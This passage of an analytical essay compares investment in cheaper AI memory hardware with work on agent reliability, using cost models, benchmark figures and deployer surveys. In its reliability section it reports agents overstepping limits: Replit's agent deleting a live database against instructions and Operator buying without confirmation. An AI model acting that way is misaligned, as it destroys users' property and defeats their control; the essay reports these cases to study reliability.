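Higher memory prices alone wouldn't overturn this result. Even if the modules cost five times as much as Kiyawat and Skadron assume, the server would still cost less than a fifth as much as the chips. But the calculation assumes each machine serves only one conversation and rereads the model's weights for every token. Operators normally let many conversations share each reading, which would make the H100s far cheaper per token. The new server might also benefit from sharing, but the 40-fold saving is unlikely to hold in practice. The estimate also relies on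 a design from the researchers' earlier work, and they didn't test a finished product.

DeepSeek-R1 is also an odd choice for showing the memory demands of long contexts. Its design compresses the KV cache so much that the cache makes up only 1 GB of the 75 GB the machine reads per token. The other 74 GB are weights.

The chips on the market handle long contexts mainly by carrying more HBM. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, which fits the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and 30 full-length conversations, while eight H100s fit the weights and 11 conversations. Operators can also move idle caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, but both are getting more expensive too. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that TrendForce expects demand for data-centre drives to grow by more than 80% in 2026, partly because agents multiply the amount of data to retrieve and cache.

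The shortage may reverse the trend towards more memory per chip. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering reducing the HBM stacks on its planned Rubin Ultra chip from 12 layers to 8. The same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips, but each chip would have a third less memory, and each gigabyte would cost 10% to 20% more in 2027. The smaller stacks would suit work with short contexts, which needs more arithmetic than memory, but an agent with a million-token history would have to spread its cache over more chips.

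## Should cheaper hardware or more reliable agents come first?

Memory is likely to stay expensive for years, and agents still break rules and fail tasks they have completed before. Companies and public funders can work on both problems, but money spent on one isn't available for the other. Hardware researchers mostly want cheaper memory, because memory limits how many people a server can handle and how much checking its operator can afford. Many researchers who study agents' failures want reliability to come first, because more memory wouldn't restore a deleted rule. The two aims can also support each other, since cheaper computation makes checks more affordable.

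### The case for hardware first

In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) call running language models "a crisis" and argue that the cost of running a model determines whether a service is viable. Both work at Google, which designs its own AI chips. They want research to focus on memory and faster connections between chips, not on faster arithmetic, because chip makers can supply that relatively easily.

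One proposal is high-bandwidth flash, which would stack the storage chips used in solid-state drives the way manufacturers stack HBM. One stack would hold 512 GB and read as fast as a stack of the newest HBM, which holds 48 GB. Flash wears out with frequent writes, so the KV cache would have to stay in HBM. But moving the weights to flash would leave more HBM for agents' histories.

Kiyawat and Skadron make a similar case for their memory servers, and *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for the next decade, also calls for memory-centred systems. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that shortages of HBM and of the capacity to attach it to processors have repeatedly limited AI chip production.

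For agents, the best argument for putting cheaper hardware first is that every check competes with ordinary work for the same memory and chips. A second attempt or a review by another model leaves less capacity for other users. Measuring reliability also takes extra computation, because researchers have to run each task several times. Cheaper memory would also help every agent at once, whereas each developer has to fix their own harness.

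One objection is that companies already have chips they don't use. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that the software vendor Cast AI found average use of 5% across tens of thousands of computing clusters on three large clouds. However, companies rent these clusters for their own use, so the figure may not apply to the servers that run Claude or GPT. A company that is short of chips also can't use the ones sitting idle in another company's cluster.

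### The case for reliability first

More memory fixes only the failures caused by too little memory. Anand (2026), a consultant, argues in the VentureBeat guest article *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* that a million-token window delays the loss of a rule and raises the bill in the meantime. Anand recommends enforcing rules outside the context, as an approval gate does. The article offers no data, and its example is a rule lost from the system prompt, although most harnesses keep the system prompt through compaction. The argument is stronger for rules that users type into the conversation.

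Rabanser and colleagues list failures that were not caused by a lack of computation. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to set minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the trial stage, with stricter standards for agents that work unsupervised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that even the leading agents are still unreliable enough to pose risks and limit deployment in many settings.

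Better hardware allows stronger models, which avoid many mistakes, but buying more computation is an uncertain way to get reliability. In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $193.93 for three passes through 12 tasks but scored below the leading Claude models. One attempt used about 60 million input tokens over 1,630 steps. Better hardware would have lowered the cost of that attempt without improving its result.

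### Using cheaper computation for checks

Many deployed agents have time for extra checks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or in pilot projects, and 66% of those who answered a question about response time said that users could wait minutes or longer. An agent that prepares an insurance request overnight could check its work several times if computation were cheap enough.

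How much computation checks save depends on how often the agent failed without them. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an agent that stops to reconsider when it is unsure. On a set of simulated household tasks, this used about 1.4 times as many tokens per attempt and raised the success rate by about 20%. The paper concludes that the agent used fewer tokens per successful task. If the gain was 20 percentage points, this is true only if the agent previously succeeded less than half the time. For example, going from 40% to 60% multiplies the success rate by 1.5, which more than offsets the extra tokens, but going from 70% to 90% multiplies it by less than 1.3, so each success takes more tokens than before.

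This calculation includes only the tokens that a failed run wastes. If a failed run also does damage, the extra checking can be worthwhile even for an agent that usually succeeds.

### What holds deployers back

Surveys of people who build or buy agents give some idea of which problem is more urgent. They include Pan and colleagues' study, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* and DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026).

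| Survey | Respondents | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Practitioners with 86 deployed or pilot systems, 2025 | Core technical performance 38%, compliance 17%, governance 3% |
| LangChain | 1,340 professionals, late 2025 | Quality 32%, slow responses 20% |
| Anthropic | Over 500 technical leaders, late 2025 | Integration 46%, data quality 42%, managing change 39% |
| DataRobot | 413 people in highly regulated industries, published in January 2026 | Hallucinations 59%, runaway costs or loops 43%, both after launch |

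The questions differ, so the percentages aren't comparable across rows. Pan and colleagues' "core technical performance" also includes the ability to serve many users, which is partly a hardware problem, as are the slow responses in LangChain's survey. But quality or reliability ranks first in three of the four surveys, and LangChain reports that fewer respondents worried about cost than in earlier years. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build coding agents, identified six main challenges between February and May 2026. These included unreliable tests and instability after model updates, but not computing cost.

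Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Teams that had chosen the most powerful models said these cost almost nothing to run compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time they saved. One team with a very large volume of work found such models too expensive and trained an open model instead.

These surveys probably understate how much price matters. Most took place before memory prices rose steeply in 2026, and they mainly reached people who could already afford agents. LangChain and DataRobot also sell software for building and managing agents.

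Some complaints about cost stem from poor reliability. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026) reports a warning from Aaron Levie, of the software company Box, that public companies can't absorb a sudden $10 million AI bill in the middle of a quarter. Lower prices would shrink that bill without making it predictable. When an agent gets stuck in a loop, the company sees a high bill, but the cause is the agent's failure to finish or stop.

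### A simple cost model

The choice between a cheaper task and a more reliable one depends on how much a failure costs. A simple model is

expected cost per task = c + qL

where c is the cost of computation, q is the probability of failure and L is the loss when the agent fails. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a fuller version that also puts a price on waiting and on cases where the model declines to answer.

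As an illustration, suppose a task costs $2 and fails 5% of the time, and that doubling the computation would reduce the failure rate to 2%. The table applies these figures to a draft text, where a failure means five minutes of corrections at $60 an hour, and to a mailbox, where a failure means 40 hours of recovery work at $50 an hour.

| Option | Expected cost | Draft text (L = $5) | Deleted mailbox (L = $2,000) |
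|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 + 0.05L | $2.25 | $102 |
| Half the price | $1 + 0.05L | $1.25 | $101 |
| Twice the computation | $4 + 0.02L | $4.10 | $44 |
| Both | $2 + 0.02L | $2.10 | $42 |

For the draft text, the lower price is clearly the best option, and extra checking is a waste of money. For the mailbox, halving the price saves one dollar, while doubling the computation saves $58. The extra computation beats the price cut once a failure costs more than $100:

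$4 + 0.02L < $1 + 0.05L, so L > $100

Doing both beats the price cut alone once a failure costs more than about $33.

In the mailbox example, every failure deletes the mail. If only one failure in ten did so and the rest cost $5 each, the average loss per failure would be about $205, and the extra computation would still be the better choice.

More generally, extra computation is worth buying when

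L > extra cost per task ÷ reduction in the probability of failure

At the original prices, the threshold is $2 ÷ 0.03, or about $67. At half price, it is about $33, so cheaper hardware makes checking worthwhile for more tasks. This is the best argument for pursuing both aims together, but checking was already worthwhile at the original prices for the most expensive failures.

*InfraBench* tested Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 on 36 attempts each. Fable passed 91.7% for a total of $57.82, and Grok passed 86.1% for $15.47. Fable therefore had two fewer failures for an extra $42.35, or about $21 per failure avoided. A difference of two attempts could easily be luck, but if it is real, Fable is the better buy when a failure costs more than about $21.

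In 2025, Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on difficult mathematics questions and found much lower thresholds. Models that reason before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When they priced each minute of waiting at $10, the threshold rose to $10. They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, since errors cost far more than computation. But a maths test doesn't measure whether an agent follows its instructions, and a more powerful model doesn't always break fewer rules.

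Some improvements cost so little that the thresholds hardly matter. If pinning a rule added one cent to a task and reduced the failure rate by one percentage point, it would pay for itself whenever a failure cost more than a dollar.

### Cheaper agents and the number of failures

The rebound effect can also increase the number of failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks at $2 each, and 5% of them fail. If the price halves and the company triples its use, then

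before: 1,000 × 5% = 50 failures

after: 3,000 × 5% = 150 failures

The company's computing bill rises from $2,000 to $3,000. To keep failures at 50, it would have to cut its failure rate to about 1.7%. Even the 2% rate in the previous example would result in 60 failures.

Supporters of cheaper hardware can reply that the company also gets three times as much work done. If each task is worth more than its expected cost, the company still gains despite the extra failures. The extra tasks may also be less risky, because people tend to use expensive agents for important work first. This reply is convincing as long as the company itself pays for the failures.

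A lower price can also make a less reliable agent attractive. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with an ordinary chat assistant and calculates how reliable the agent must be for people to prefer it. If the agent saves $3 per task and a failure costs $100, it can fail three percentage points more often and still be the better choice. If a failure costs $1,000, it can fail only 0.3 points more often.

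### Harm that can't be undone

An average doesn't distinguish rare, large losses from frequent, small ones. An agent that loses $100 in one task out of 20 has the same expected loss, $5 per task, as one that loses $100,000 in one task out of 20,000. A small firm might easily survive a $100 loss but go bankrupt after losing $100,000. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

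The model could in principle account for disasters with a larger L, but the result would then depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can estimate well. A fixed limit on the rate of disasters is easier to apply. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that looks for the cheapest setup among those that meet a reliability threshold and keep catastrophic failures below a set rate. If the limit were one deleted mailbox in 1,000 runs, all four options in the table would exceed it, whatever their price, and the user would need something different, such as an approval gate on the delete tool.

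A strict limit can also rule out useful agents. Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring less of an agent whose work a person approves. They argue that an agent that gets 90% of tasks right may be a good assistant, even though it would be unacceptable working without supervision.

### Who bears the losses

The company that chooses an agent isn't always the one harmed by the agent's mistakes. If an agent deletes a customer's message, the customer may never get an answer. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a New York City chatbot that gave business owners illegal advice. The owners could have faced the consequences of following it.

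Suppose a failure costs $150 in total but the company bears only $20 of that. Even after the hardware price cut, the company doesn't buy extra checking, because its expected cost is $2.00 without it and $2.40 with it. If everyone's losses are counted, the expected cost is $8.50 without the extra checking and $5.00 with it.

Zellinger and Thomson's own example has this gap. They estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis by multiplying the average malpractice payout, about $500,000, by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500. They give the result as about $1,000 in one place, but these figures multiply to $333. The estimate covers what doctors or their insurers pay and leaves out the harm to patients who don't sue.

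Legal liability can move some of these losses back to the company. A tribunal in British Columbia confirmed in 2024 that companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. Liability works less well when the injured person can't tell that an agent caused the problem, or when the loss is too small to be worth a claim.

### The cost of human review

In most deployed systems, people still do much of the checking. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore treats reliability as a property of the agent and its human supervisors together, and adds the supervisors' time to the cost.

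Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each task, at $5, and catches four fifths of the failures. The expected cost per task becomes $2 + $5 + 0.01L. Halving the price of computation would save $1 per task, while an agent reliable enough to need review on only one task in five would save $4. So where people check every task, better reliability would save more than cheaper computation.

The harness can also send only the risky decisions to a person. The formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) implies that it should do so when

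chance of error × cost of an error > extra cost of asking a person

If asking costs $1 more than letting the agent decide, and an error costs $100, the harness should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%. This rule requires a good estimate of that chance, but agents' own confidence is often a poor guide.

Cheaper computation could allow models to replace some human reviewers, but Pan and colleagues found that every interviewed team that used a model as a judge still combined it with human review. Some of these teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the others.

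### Users who can't afford an agent

The cost model covers only tasks that people give to an agent, so it leaves out people who can't afford one. Suppose a student would accept a total cost of at most $2 for help with the draft text. The total, including errors, is $2.25 at the starting price, $2.10 with lower prices and extra checking, and $1.25 with lower prices alone, so the student would use the agent only in the last case. A policy that puts reliability first could leave such users without an agent.

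But poorer users are less able to absorb a loss. A deleted file or a mistaken $200 payment may only inconvenience a company but be a serious problem for a student. Poorer users need low prices for harmless tasks and the same protection as anyone else for dangerous ones. Pinning and approval gates suit them well because both use little computation.

### Who decides

No single organisation decides whether cheaper hardware or more reliable agents come first. Chip and memory makers decide how much to produce, and they earn money from an agent's failed runs as well as its successful ones. Their products can make it cheaper to check an agent's work, but they can't ensure that the agent's harness retains its instructions. AI laboratories have more choice, because they can use the same chips to serve more customers, offer longer contexts or test their models more thoroughly.

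Companies that deploy agents choose the harness, the permissions and the amount of human review, and they can improve all three without waiting for cheaper hardware. Many have money to spend, but few fully trust agents with essential work. EY (2026) surveyed technology executives in May, and 76% expected AI investment to rise by at least 20% within a year. In a survey of more than 600 technology leaders reported by Fortune (2025), only 6% fully trusted agents with essential business processes from start to finish.

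Public funders can pay for work that companies have little reason to do. Kiyawat and Skadron's memory research received support from a programme sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability research had support from Princeton University and two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, and free computation from OpenAI and Google. Two papers are too few to show how public money is divided overall. A company that bears only part of the losses from unreliable agents has too little reason to pay for reliability, and this strengthens the case for public funding of independent tests. Memory makers, by contrast, can already expect to profit from producing more memory, because their customers are short of it.
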